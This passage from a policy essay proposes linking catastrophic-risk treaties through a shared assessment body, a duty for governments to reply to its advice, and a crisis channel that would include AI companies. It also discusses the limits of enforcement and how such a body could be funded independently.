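A broader combination would leave each treaty with its own rules and inspectors, add a common body to assess all the threats together, and set up a crisis channel between the people who would have to respond. If a group of countries planned a solar geoengineering programme, the assessment body would ask specialists on nuclear war and pandemics how either catastrophe might interrupt the spraying, then estimate how much warming the programme could safely mask. Had it existed earlier, the body might also have asked the ozone treaty's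 members about hydrofluorocarbons long before 2016.

Governments could ignore its advice, as they often ignore scientists. A duty to reply would make this harder. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but cannot change aviation rules. The transport department has 90 days to say whether it will follow a recommendation from the board and, if not, why. Treaty bodies could accept a similar duty without giving up any power to decide.

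The crisis channel would do some of what the UN's proposed emergency platform would have done. It would need to include AI companies as well as governments, but it could start small. An opinion piece in Asia Times recommends that the great powers set up crisis mechanisms and cooperate on specific issues such as pandemics, without waiting for a grand settlement. If the United States and China opened their AI incident channel to other countries, Australia could learn of a break-in like the one at Medicare much sooner.

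This combination would avoid the worst danger of a single authority, because nobody who captured the assessment body would control inspectors or police. For the same reason, it would do little to stop a government determined to cheat. Rhodes and Kemp found that even where international law covers a catastrophic threat, the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement, and better advice would not provide them. The assessment body would also have to be independent enough to criticise the countries that paid for it. Governments could pay fixed shares several years in advance, so that none could punish an unwelcome report by cutting off the money.
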